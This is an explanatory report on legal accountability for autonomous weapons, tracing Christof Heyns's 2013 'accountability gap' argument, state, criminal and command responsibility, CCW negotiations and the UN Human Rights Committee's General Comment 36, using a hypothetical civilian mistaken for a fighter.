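# Accountability for autonomous weapons: what UN human rights bodies and the Secretary-General have said

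## The forms of legal responsibility and the UN bodies involved

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon kills people whom the law protects, there may be no human who chose them as targets, and criminal law in particular usually assigns blame by tracing a harm to someone's choice. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned the Human Rights Council that nobody might be answerable for such deaths. UN human rights bodies and arms-control diplomats have argued over the warning ever since, often disagreeing about what an autonomous weapon is and which kind of responsibility is at stake.

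### What makes a weapon autonomous

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called these weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs). He used a definition endorsed by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, under which the decisive feature is the machine's own "choice" of target and of lethal force. He kept "choice" in quotation marks because autonomy in a robot implies neither free will nor moral agency. He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable settings. Autonomous machines work in open and changing surroundings, so their behaviour may be unpredictable, especially when they meet other autonomous systems.

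Engineers and lawyers describe the human role by reference to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, as with a remotely piloted drone, the weapon fires only when a person decides it should. With a human on the loop, the machine makes the decisions while a supervisor watches and can override them. With humans out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation, but people still set the system's goals and switch it on. Heyns described these actions as belonging to a "wider loop".

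Heyns doubted that a supervisor's power to override a robot is always meaningful, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. In such cases he treated the human as out of the loop in fact, and the weapon as a LAR. To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice it, have some reason to doubt it and act before the weapon fires. More time does not help a supervisor whose screen shows only the machine's conclusion. A stop button alone is therefore poor evidence that the person beside it controlled the weapon.

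States took much longer to settle on a definition. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a United Nations report summarising governments' views for the General Assembly, the Secretary-General recorded that no internationally agreed definition existed. Several states wanted to exclude certain air and missile defence systems that armed forces had used for decades. Government experts meeting in Geneva adopted a working characterisation on 4 September 2026. As quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life.

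The important word is "capable". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explained that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation chosen by military personnel and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Giving a weapon a class of targets does not take it outside the characterisation. The distinction bears on responsibility because in the first case a person chose what to attack. The international lawyer Aurel Sari objects in EJIL: Talk! that the wording may be too loose. In a network of sensors and weapons, a component could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack, and it may not be possible to say in advance which components will. If Sari is right, it will be harder to determine whose conduct belongs to "the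 weapon".

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners answer these worries by demanding "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much a human must understand, decide and be able to stop when a weapon uses force. No treaty defines it, but the elements that states listed for the 2024 United Nations report give a fair idea of what it covers: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and the ability to change the mission or switch the system off. Other governments thought the concept unhelpful and opposed any single standard. The United States has long used different wording, and its 2012 directive, which Heyns commended, required "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force".

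The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of such control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, said in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that control is meaningful only if people have tested the weapon in realistic and varied conditions and can adequately predict what it will do.

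The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), a draft by the government experts in Geneva, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which negotiators had changed to "control and human judgment" by September 2026. Türkiye joined the consensus but said, according to the United Nations transcript, that these words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. Russia holds that each state should decide for itself what forms control takes. States therefore still disagree considerably about what duty the agreed phrase imposes.

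### The routes to responsibility

International law can hold someone responsible for an unlawful attack in several ways, which differ in what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. The ICRC working paper gives the example of an autonomous weapon striking a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a time but had since returned to purely civilian use.

**State responsibility** is the duty of a state to answer for, and repair, breaches of international law attributable to it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard version of the rules in articles it completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. A claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it breached one of the state's obligations. Attribution is usually easier to show when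 a national army launches the weapon, because armed forces are an organ of the state, which answers for them even when they exceed their orders. It is harder when a militia or a private company operates the weapon, because the claimant may have to prove that the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation.

The deaths of the bus passengers do not by themselves prove a breach, because some civilian deaths are lawful under the law of war. The claimant has to identify a broken rule, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A state can break that rule without wanting to kill civilians. Another state can bring the claim before the International Court of Justice only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Victims can sometimes go to a regional human rights court, and many disputes are handled only through diplomacy. A state found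 responsible must stop the breach and make full reparation through restitution, compensation or a formal acknowledgement of the wrong, but this form of responsibility does not carry prison sentences.

**Individual criminal responsibility** means that a person can be punished for a crime. The defendant might be the soldier who activated the weapon, the officer who ordered its use or, in principle, a programmer or a minister. The prosecutor must prove a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, that state of mind is normally intent and knowledge. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness for certain attacks on civilians. An officer who attacked a bus carrying civilians, honestly believing that it was carrying soldiers, did not intend to attack civilians, even if the officer's checks were careless. The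 state may therefore have breached international law even though no individual is guilty of a war crime.

National courts and courts martial hear most such cases. The International Criminal Court can hear a case only where it has jurisdiction and national authorities are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. It tries only individuals, not states or machines. It sentences those it convicts to prison and can also order them to pay reparations to victims.

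**Command responsibility** is a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. It is a form of individual criminal responsibility, and it punishes a failure to act. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute the prosecutor has to prove:

- that forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly
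- that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit it
- that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.

For civilian superiors the mental test is stricter, and requires knowledge or conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated the crimes.

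Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims, contains an older version of the rule. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. Article 86 makes superiors answerable if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Heyns cited the Protocol for a single "knew or should have known" test, but the Protocol's wording is somewhat narrower because it depends on information the superior actually had. In both treaties, the rule depends on wrongdoing by a human subordinate. If the officer who launched the weapon at the bus committed no crime, a prosecutor cannot use article 28 against the officer's commander. A commander who knowingly orders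 an unlawful attack, however, is directly liable for giving the order.

In **civil claims**, the passengers' families might sue the manufacturer, the programmer or the government for compensation in a national court, usually under a lower standard of proof than in a criminal court. For negligence, they must prove that carelessness caused the harm. Under strict product liability, they need only prove that a product defect caused it. Heyns reported a proposal to treat makers of autonomous weapons in a similar way, but noted that courts had hardly tested such laws on robots. Suing a foreign government is harder still because of state immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from civil claims in Italian courts over crimes by German forces in the Second World War.

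State and individual responsibility can apply to the same act, and establishing one does not remove the other. The Rome Statute expressly provides that its rules on individuals do not affect the responsibility of states. After the killings at Srebrenica in 1995, an international tribunal convicted individuals of genocide, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent that genocide. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) took the same approach to autonomous weapons: states, parties to a conflict and individuals all remain responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

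### The law of war and human rights law

The rules an attack can break depend on which body of law governs it. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, allows fighters to kill enemy fighters but requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. International human rights law protects individuals against states in war and peace. In policing, it permits lethal force only as a last resort, where strictly necessary to protect life. Heyns thought autonomous weapons were bound to have difficulty meeting those stricter requirements, and the ICRC considers that using them against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with those requirements. The right to life still applies during war, but courts largely use humanitarian law to judge whether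 a killing in the conduct of hostilities was arbitrary.

### Who speaks for the UN, and with what legal force

Several UN bodies have taken positions on these weapons, and readers can easily mistake a recommendation from one of them for a rule.

| Body | Who chooses it | Legal force of its texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | The General Assembly elects 47 member states | Resolutions are recommendations |
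| Special Rapporteur | The Human Rights Council appoints an independent expert | Reports bind no state |
| Human Rights Committee | Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights elect 18 independent experts | Authoritative readings of a binding treaty, without binding force of their own |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | The Secretary-General appoints, with the General Assembly's approval | Statements and reports bind no state |
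| Secretary-General | The General Assembly appoints, on the Security Council's recommendation | Reports and appeals bind no state |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN member states belong | Resolutions addressed to states are recommendations |

The Human Rights Council and the Human Rights Committee are easily confused. The Council is a political body in which governments vote. The Committee is a group of experts who interpret the Covenant, examine states' reports and consider complaints from individuals against states that have accepted that procedure. Its interpretations carry the most legal weight of the human rights texts, because the Covenant is binding and the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives them great weight.

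A non-binding text can restate a binding rule. When Heyns wrote that arbitrary killing is unlawful, states were already bound by that rule through article 6 of the Covenant and customary law. His recommendation of national moratoria on LARs, by contrast, rested on no existing duty, and governments were free to ignore it. According to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026), 152 states supported General Assembly resolution 78/241 of December 2023, with four against and 11 abstaining. This majority created no new obligation either, although lawyers may cite it as evidence of what states believe the law to be.

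Binding rules on autonomous weapons would have to come from a treaty, and states have mainly discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and works through separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol would bind only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, which keeps the major military powers participating but allows any party to block a proposal by formally objecting.

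In 2016 the parties to the CCW created the Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss autonomous weapons. The group cannot make law. Its last mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It did so by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Around 100 countries then wanted legally binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that the parties' conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks to develop rules within two years.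 The pledge left the legal status of those rules open.

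## The accountability gap in Christof Heyns's 2013 report

In a 2010 report to the General Assembly (A/65/321), Heyns's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, Philip Alston, had already asked who would be responsible for killings by robots. He saw less of a problem here with remotely piloted weapons, because a human still decides to fire and investigators can usually identify the responsible operator or commander. He thought that both state and individual responsibility would become harder to apply as automation increased. He asked whether the person responsible for a robot's unlawful killing of civilians would be the programmer, the officials who approved the program, or a soldier who could have supervised the robot and chose not to. He also asked whether there might be unlawful killings for which no individual should be held responsible.

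Alston recommended that the Secretary-General convene an expert group of officials, human rights lawyers, philosophers and scientists. He wanted the group to consider safety standards at least as high as those for comparable crewed weapons, testing before deployment, and recording systems that would help investigators. Heyns repeated the proposal in 2013 and added a call for national moratoria. He also developed Alston's questions into an argument with a legal conclusion.

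### Heyns's argument, step by step

Heyns made the argument in paragraphs 75 to 81 of his report, A/HRC/23/47. It runs as follows:

1. Accountability depends on both individual and state responsibility. Without the prospect of it, deterrence weakens and civilians lose protection.
2. Robots have no moral agency, so nobody can hold them responsible for a killing in any recognisable way.
3. The remaining candidates are software programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, military commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders.
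4. These candidates are hard to hold liable. Commanders may not understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal punishment. A vast number of people help to make the weapon, and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.
5. If every candidate proves "inappropriate or impractical", a "responsibility vacuum" will emerge, and with it impunity for all use of LARs.
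6. If the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, its use "should be considered unethical and unlawful".

Heyns worded most of this conditionally, writing of a "potential" gap. He did not rule out every candidate for responsibility, because he named subordinates and political leaders without discussing them. His list also omits the state, though he had just called state responsibility fundamental.

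The last step in Heyns's argument has the weakest legal basis. To support it, he cited work on the ethics of robotics, including an article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, but no treaty or judgment. Later in the report, he explained that existing weapons bans rest on other grounds, such as indiscriminate effects or unnecessary suffering. His conclusion is best read as a proposal about what the law should be.

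### The civilian holding a piece of metal

In paragraph 74, Heyns described a situation in which an autonomous weapon might not meet the requirements of humanitarian law. The weapon has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Heyns did not ask who would answer for a mistake in this example. The facts and legal analysis below are a hypothetical application of his argument, except for points attributed to him or to others.

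Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon into a town where enemy fighters wear no uniform. The software classifies a civilian carrying a steel pipe as a fighter with a rocket launcher, and the weapon kills him. The weapon had passed its tests, and nobody in the army wanted to kill civilians.

Putting the weapon itself on trial would be pointless. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, adds two reasons to Heyns's point about moral agency: international tribunals generally try only human beings, and a machine cannot experience punishment.

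The soldier who switched the weapon on is the person most directly involved in the death. A prosecutor would have to prove that the soldier meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, was reckless about the risk of doing so. The prosecution would probably fail because the soldier relied on a tested weapon and never saw the man.

Heyns thought it worth considering command responsibility for the soldier's commander, because commanders can already be held responsible for human subordinates who act autonomously. His main doubt was whether commanders would understand the software. Human Rights Watch identifies a more basic obstacle. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, but a machine cannot commit one because it has no mental state, and in this case the soldier has not committed one either.

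The programmer may have trained the software on too few images of people carrying tools. That might be negligent, but it is not the same as intending to kill civilians, and the programmer probably finished the work long before anyone chose to use the weapon in this town.

The man's family could sue the company that built or sold the weapon. Even under strict product liability, they would have to prove a defect, and Human Rights Watch points out that a civilian death does not prove one, since some civilian deaths are lawful in war. The company may also be immune. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, US law barred the passengers' heirs from suing the government and protected the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon.

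A defence minister who approved the purchase is even further removed from the killing. A prosecutor would have very little basis for a case unless the minister intended or knew of unlawful attacks.

Every criminal case therefore probably fails, and the civil claims may fail too. But the killing is attributable to the state, because its army launched the weapon, and a claimant could argue that the army did too little to verify the target.

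The result would be much the same if a human sniper had honestly mistaken the pipe for a launcher. The sniper would not be a war criminal, although investigators could at least question the sniper about what happened. Using a machine makes more difference when a human would have been guilty of the same act. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian is culpable even if the commander knew nothing, but there may be no culprit when a weapon independently attacks a civilian whom nobody intended to harm.

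The analysis changes if, before the operation, the commander reads test results showing that the software often confuses tools with weapons, and launches it anyway. Command responsibility still does not fit, but the commander could be directly liable for the decision to launch. Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that war crimes require "willful" conduct, which can mean intent or recklessness depending on the violation. Where recklessness is enough, this commander could well be convicted. Conviction would be harder at the International Criminal Court, whose general rule requires awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of a serious risk may not be enough. Human Rights Watch goes further and writes that a human could be directly responsible only for deploying a robot intending to commit a crime, which seems too narrow for courts that accept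 recklessness.

### Heyns's proposed remedies

Heyns did not treat the gap as unavoidable. Paragraph 81 contains five suggestions, which would help in the pipe case to different degrees.

| Heyns's suggestion | Likely effect in the pipe case |
|---|---|
| Assign responsibility in advance, as a condition of use | The family knows which officer answers for the weapon, but the officer still lacks the guilty mind that a war crime requires |
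| Install recording devices and review all footage after lethal use, whatever the status of the person killed | Investigators can see what the sensors detected |
| Split responsibility between the candidates | The army, the programmer and the manufacturer could share the cost of compensation |
| Amend the rules on command responsibility | A commander could be liable for failing to control a weapon, without a crime by a subordinate |
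| Emphasise state responsibility over individual responsibility, except when non-state actors use the weapons | The state owes reparation if its precautions fell short |

Recording is the most practical of these. In paragraph 52 Heyns wrote that robots can leave a digital trail, which might allow better scrutiny than is often possible with soldiers. This depends on the design, and Alston had reported concerns that some unmanned systems did not archive information, which would let soldiers blame the machine. A recording can also help prove what a commander knew. If the weapon kills a second man carrying a pipe, footage of the first death is evidence that the commander had been warned. Human Rights Watch asks whether such a warning would cover only that robot or every robot running the same software. Getting access to the footage is also a problem, because the army holds it and, as Human Rights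 Watch expects, the government may call it a state secret.

Responsibility is easier to split for compensation than for criminal guilt, because several defendants can each pay part of the damages, but a criminal court has to find the required state of mind in each person it convicts. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 6)* expresses doubt that anyone could fairly decide how far up the chain of command, or how far back in time, criminal responsibility should reach. Amending the law of command responsibility would avoid some of this difficulty, but states would have to agree to the change, which would in effect create a new offence of failing to supervise a weapon.

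### The dispute over whether the gap exists

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "accountability gap". The phrase can mean that no person or body answers for an unlawful death, or that no individual faces punishment for it. State responsibility closes a large part of the first gap when a national army uses the weapon, but it does not cover armed groups that no state controls, and it is of limited use to victims who have no court in which to bring a claim. It does not close the second gap at all.

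Human Rights Watch focuses on individual accountability, though it concedes that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. It considers individual accountability necessary because punishment deters future offenders and shows victims that someone has been condemned for the harm. It also argues that naming the guilty person helps avoid collective blame, which can lead to revenge.

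Opponents of a ban begin with the person who chooses the weapon. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Michael Schmitt (2013) argued that *Losing Humanity*, an earlier Human Rights Watch report, had blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Attackers must already choose the available means likely to cause the least civilian harm, if this is feasible and sacrifices no military advantage. According to Schmitt, they may therefore use an autonomous weapon only to achieve something less harmful systems could not. He added that a ban could put civilians at greater risk, because an autonomous weapon might have more precise sensors than a crewed one or carry non-lethal arms.

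A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog similarly treats autonomous systems as weapons rather than substitute soldiers. On this view, lawyers should assess the human commander's decision to deploy the weapon, in light of what was known at the time.

Under this reasoning, the human decision to examine in the pipe case is the officer's choice to send the weapon into a town full of people in plain clothes, when a remotely piloted drone might have given an operator time to look again. But a poor choice of weapon can breach the duty to take precautions without being a war crime. Schmitt argues persuasively that existing law governs these weapons, but that does not mean a court could convict someone whenever one of them kills unlawfully.

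In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also opposed a ban. They preferred codes of conduct that would develop gradually from existing legal and ethical principles. They thought automation might make force more precise and less harmful to nearby civilians. If they are right about precision, insisting that there must always be someone to prosecute could block the use of a weapon that would have killed fewer people.

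Researchers at Human Rights Watch accept that a court could convict a programmer or operator who had criminal intent, but they foresee many cases without it. They also doubt that armies would use the weapons only in the safe settings that supporters describe. Supporters of cluster munitions made similar arguments about military targets in unpopulated deserts, but even generally responsible armies used those munitions widely in populated areas. The researchers also reject no-fault compensation, which some governments use for vaccine injuries, because such schemes pay victims without condemning anyone.

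These are serious reasons for caution, but they are stronger as policy than as law. The duty to prosecute that Human Rights Watch relies on covers grave breaches, such as wilfully targeting civilians. If nobody acted wilfully, there may be no such crime to prosecute. Crootof accepts this and argues that nobody should be criminally liable in such cases. *War Torts* instead proposes holding states accountable for serious violations of humanitarian law, by analogy with the civil law of accidents. This is close to Heyns's suggestion to put more emphasis on the state. It would give victims a defendant, but not the punishment of individuals that Human Rights Watch wants.

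### The moral vacuum

In paragraphs 92 to 94, Heyns raised a separate objection that no reform of liability could meet. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if autonomous weapons complied with humanitarian law and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no other consideration could justify their use. The objection rests on the belief that a human being must decide to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. Without such a decision, there could be a vacuum of moral as well as legal responsibility.

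The pipe case shows the difference. A law could require the state to compensate the family and name an officer who must answer for the weapon. That would deal with much of the legal problem, but no human would have considered this particular man before he died. The moral objection would apply even if he had been an enemy fighter and the attack had been lawful.

Kevin Jon Heller (2023) challenges this kind of objection, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) is Heller's reply to Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Bo, who had accused him of too much optimism about technology. Heyns had anticipated part of Heller's case. He acknowledged that robots would not typically act out of revenge or panic, but answered that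 human soldiers can also show grace and compassion beyond what the law demands. Even if Heller is right about how soldiers behave, this affects the moral objection much more than the legal one, because a court would still have to decide whom to hold responsible when a machine kills the wrong person.

### The moratoria, the panel and the Council debate

Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to urge every state to adopt a national moratorium on at least testing, making, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using LARs. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted the Council to invite the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel of experts, which would publish a report within a year.

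The Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013. Mary Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*, published a transcript for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and counted two dozen states that addressed the subject. Several took up responsibility directly:

- Sierra Leone asked who would be to blame if robots broke the law.
- Switzerland said that states may never delegate their responsibility for the use of lethal force.
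- France stressed the full responsibility of military and political leaders, and said it neither possessed nor intended to acquire such weapons.
- Mexico wanted legal accountability for acquiring, developing and transferring the weapons as well as for using them.

The UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, asked in a statement read on her behalf how accountability could be maintained once humans no longer made the final decision.

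Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratoria. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the use of the weapons, as states had done with blinding lasers. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and had no plans to support a ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, reported that the United Kingdom had also rejected a moratorium, but in Wareham's transcript the British delegate spoke only of a ban.

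The United States told the Council that some weapons already in service met Heyns's basic definition, including the Aegis and Patriot air defences, which can operate autonomously under human supervision. Heyns had written that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Under the American reading, the proposed moratoria would have covered weapons that armed forces had relied on for decades. The problem has grown since then. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

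Brazil, Switzerland and Sierra Leone supported the high-level panel. Austria found the idea interesting but thought the Council was the wrong place for it, and France questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also preferred other forums. Brazil and France suggested the CCW. According to the meeting summary in Ain o Salish Kendra's *Human Rights Council Hold Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions* (2013), Heyns replied that both the disarmament and human rights communities should deal with the issue.

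Sweden, which traditionally drafted the Council's resolutions on extrajudicial executions, said it would present another in 2014. But the Council never issued the call for moratoria, and the High Commissioner never convened the panel. In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold informal expert talks on autonomous weapons. The talks opened in Geneva in May 2014.

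## How UN human rights bodies developed the argument after 2013

Heyns remained Special Rapporteur until July 2016 and later joined the Human Rights Committee, so he contributed to several of the texts that followed his 2013 warning. In these texts, UN experts started from the right to life in article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They wrote less about which individual a court could punish for a machine's error and more about a state's duties after a death.

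### What the right to life requires after a death

Article 6 forbids arbitrary killing, and UN bodies read it as also obliging states to find out how people died. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (CCPR/C/GC/36), adopted in 2018, gives the fullest account of this duty. Under paragraph 27, a state that knows or should have known of a potentially unlawful death must investigate it and, where appropriate, prosecute. Disciplinary measures are generally not enough, and the state must normally open a criminal investigation. Under paragraph 28, investigations must be independent, impartial, prompt and thorough.

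The Committee refers states to the Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016) for the standard of investigation. The Protocol is a UN manual, not a treaty, and was revised while Heyns was Special Rapporteur. Under the Protocol, investigators must at least try to identify the victim, preserve evidence, find witnesses and establish the cause and circumstances of the death. They must also determine who was involved and what responsibility each person bears.

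Neither text explains how to do this when a machine selected the target. In the hypothetical case where an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian with a steel pipe for a fighter with a rocket launcher, an investigation could fail at several points.

An investigation can start only if someone learns that there is something to investigate. A sniper's team might notice afterwards that the dead man was holding a pipe rather than a weapon. If an autonomous weapon killed him while out of contact and logged him as a fighter, the army may record the attack as a success.

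Investigators then need records. Paragraph 28 requires states to take appropriate measures to establish "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals". Investigators can ask a human shooter for those reasons, but with a machine they depend on sensor data and software. A classification score does not necessarily explain why the software mistook a pipe for a launcher. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys any data it has not transmitted.

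Even whether a machine chose the target can be hard to establish. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones had killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier. Yet Al-Monitor (2026) had reported in August that, according to experts, there was no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. Outsiders can hardly resolve this disagreement without mission data, which armed forces usually control.

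The third difficulty is finding a decision-maker. Investigators could probably identify the soldier who launched the weapon, but not anyone who decided to kill this particular man. They would have to work backwards to the people who approved the software, read the test results and chose the town. The Committee wants investigators to examine whether superiors are responsible for violations by their subordinates, but that helps less when the subordinate did nothing wrong.

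All of this affects the family's remedy, because relatives told only that "the system made an error" would have little basis for a claim. Relatives should receive relevant details of the investigation, have legal standing in it and be able to present evidence. If investigators find a violation, the state owes full reparation. Under paragraph 56, withholding information about the circumstances of a death may violate the relatives' own rights even when the killing was lawful.

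In A/HRC/26/36, his 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns wrote that a state violates the right to life itself if it does not properly investigate a death after the use of force. He noted that states had been found to violate this right even where the evidence could not firmly attribute the killing to them. It follows that a government using a weapon whose attacks it cannot reconstruct risks breaching article 6, whether or not anyone committed a crime. The victim's family would have to prove only that the state had failed to investigate properly, not who selected the target.

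This is a considerable advance on the 2013 argument, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be prosecuted. States have a duty to prosecute only if investigators find enough incriminating evidence, and a thorough inquiry into the pipe case might properly end without a defendant. Paragraph 20 of the general comment could make that outcome somewhat less likely, because it requires states to criminalise negligent as well as intentional homicide. A national court might then convict a careless officer or engineer who lacked the state of mind required for a war crime. How far such a law applies in combat would depend on the country.

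### Heyns turns to policing

Heyns presented A/HRC/26/36 to the Human Rights Council on 12 June 2014. Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) noted that most of the report is about police use of force. Paragraphs 142 to 145 concern autonomous weapons. Heyns welcomed the new talks under the CCW but asked the Council to keep the subject on its own agenda. The use of drones outside established armed conflicts had made him fear that states would use autonomous weapons there too, although human rights law limits killing more strictly outside armed conflict.

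He did not repeat the accountability argument in those paragraphs, but his comments on police officers bear on it. He wanted mandatory reporting whenever officers use firearms, command responsibility for their superiors, and independent outside oversight. He also criticised national laws that grant police immunity, sometimes on condition that they acted in "good faith". Laws with that condition would especially protect an officer who relied on an autonomous weapon, since trusting an approved machine will usually look like good faith.

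Heyns developed the policing argument further in A/69/265, his report to the General Assembly later that year. Police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances and intentions before using force. Heyns doubted that autonomous systems could understand human intentions well enough to judge how much force was permissible. In paragraph 86 he asked whether such weapons could be lawful in law enforcement at all, even if they used less lethal force. He had also come to think that the word "lethal" in his own term LARs restricted the debate too much, because machines might use tear gas or electric shocks instead of bullets. A German company had already developed automatic systems that released tear gas at people who ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area.

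In paragraph 67, Heyns argued that where technology gives a state a better ability to moderate and monitor force, the state has a heightened responsibility to do so and to account for how it uses its discretion. On this reasoning, a police force could not cite the complexity of its equipment as an excuse for failing to explain a decision. If the equipment can record every decision, the force has less justification for that failure.

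In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, then Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association, published a joint report on managing assemblies (A/HRC/31/66). They recommended that autonomous weapon systems requiring no meaningful human control be prohibited, and that remotely controlled force be used only with the greatest caution. In 2013 Heyns had asked only for a moratorium while states worked out the rules.

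### General Comment 36 and its critics

Heyns had also suggested in 2014 that the Human Rights Committee consider writing a new general comment on the right to life. The Committee adopted introductory wording on new weapons in April 2018, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018). The Committee finished the comment that autumn.

In paragraph 65, the Committee says states that deploy, use, sell, buy or develop weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". It gives the example of autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which raise difficult questions, including about legal responsibility for their use. It concludes that states should not develop such systems and put them into operation, in war or peace, unless their use has been shown to comply with article 6 and the rest of international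 law.

The Committee's position is more cautious than Heyns's conclusion that a weapon is unlawful if nobody can be responsible for its effects. The Committee treats responsibility as an open question, but expects an answer before anyone uses the weapon. This puts the burden of justification on the state rather than on the eventual victims. But the Committee did not specify who has to be satisfied, or on what evidence. Parties to Additional Protocol I must already review the legality of new weapons, but they conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them. A government could therefore declare that its weapon conforms with article 6 and keep its reasons secret.

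Some governments and military lawyers object that humanitarian law, as the more specialised law, should govern killing in war. The Committee concedes much of this in paragraph 64, which states that lethal force that complies with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. But it adds that the two bodies of law complement each other, and that an attack that endangers civilians because the attacker failed to take the required precautions also violates article 6. Members also discussed collateral deaths, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the Second Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2018), but the final text of paragraph 64 sets no separate rule for them.

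Human rights law contributes most after an attack. States should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. They must also investigate suspected violations of article 6. In the pipe case, the army would have to investigate why it sent an autonomous weapon into the town, and perhaps explain publicly whether a remotely piloted drone had been available.

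The Minnesota Protocol makes some allowance for combat. After an attack that appears to have caused casualties, the armed forces should assess what happened, including the accuracy of the targeting. The Protocol requires a full investigation if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, and at least further inquiry if a lesser violation is suspected. The family of someone killed by mistake in battle can therefore expect less investigation than the family of someone shot by police. The first assessment is particularly important with an autonomous weapon, because without it nobody may discover the grounds for suspicion.

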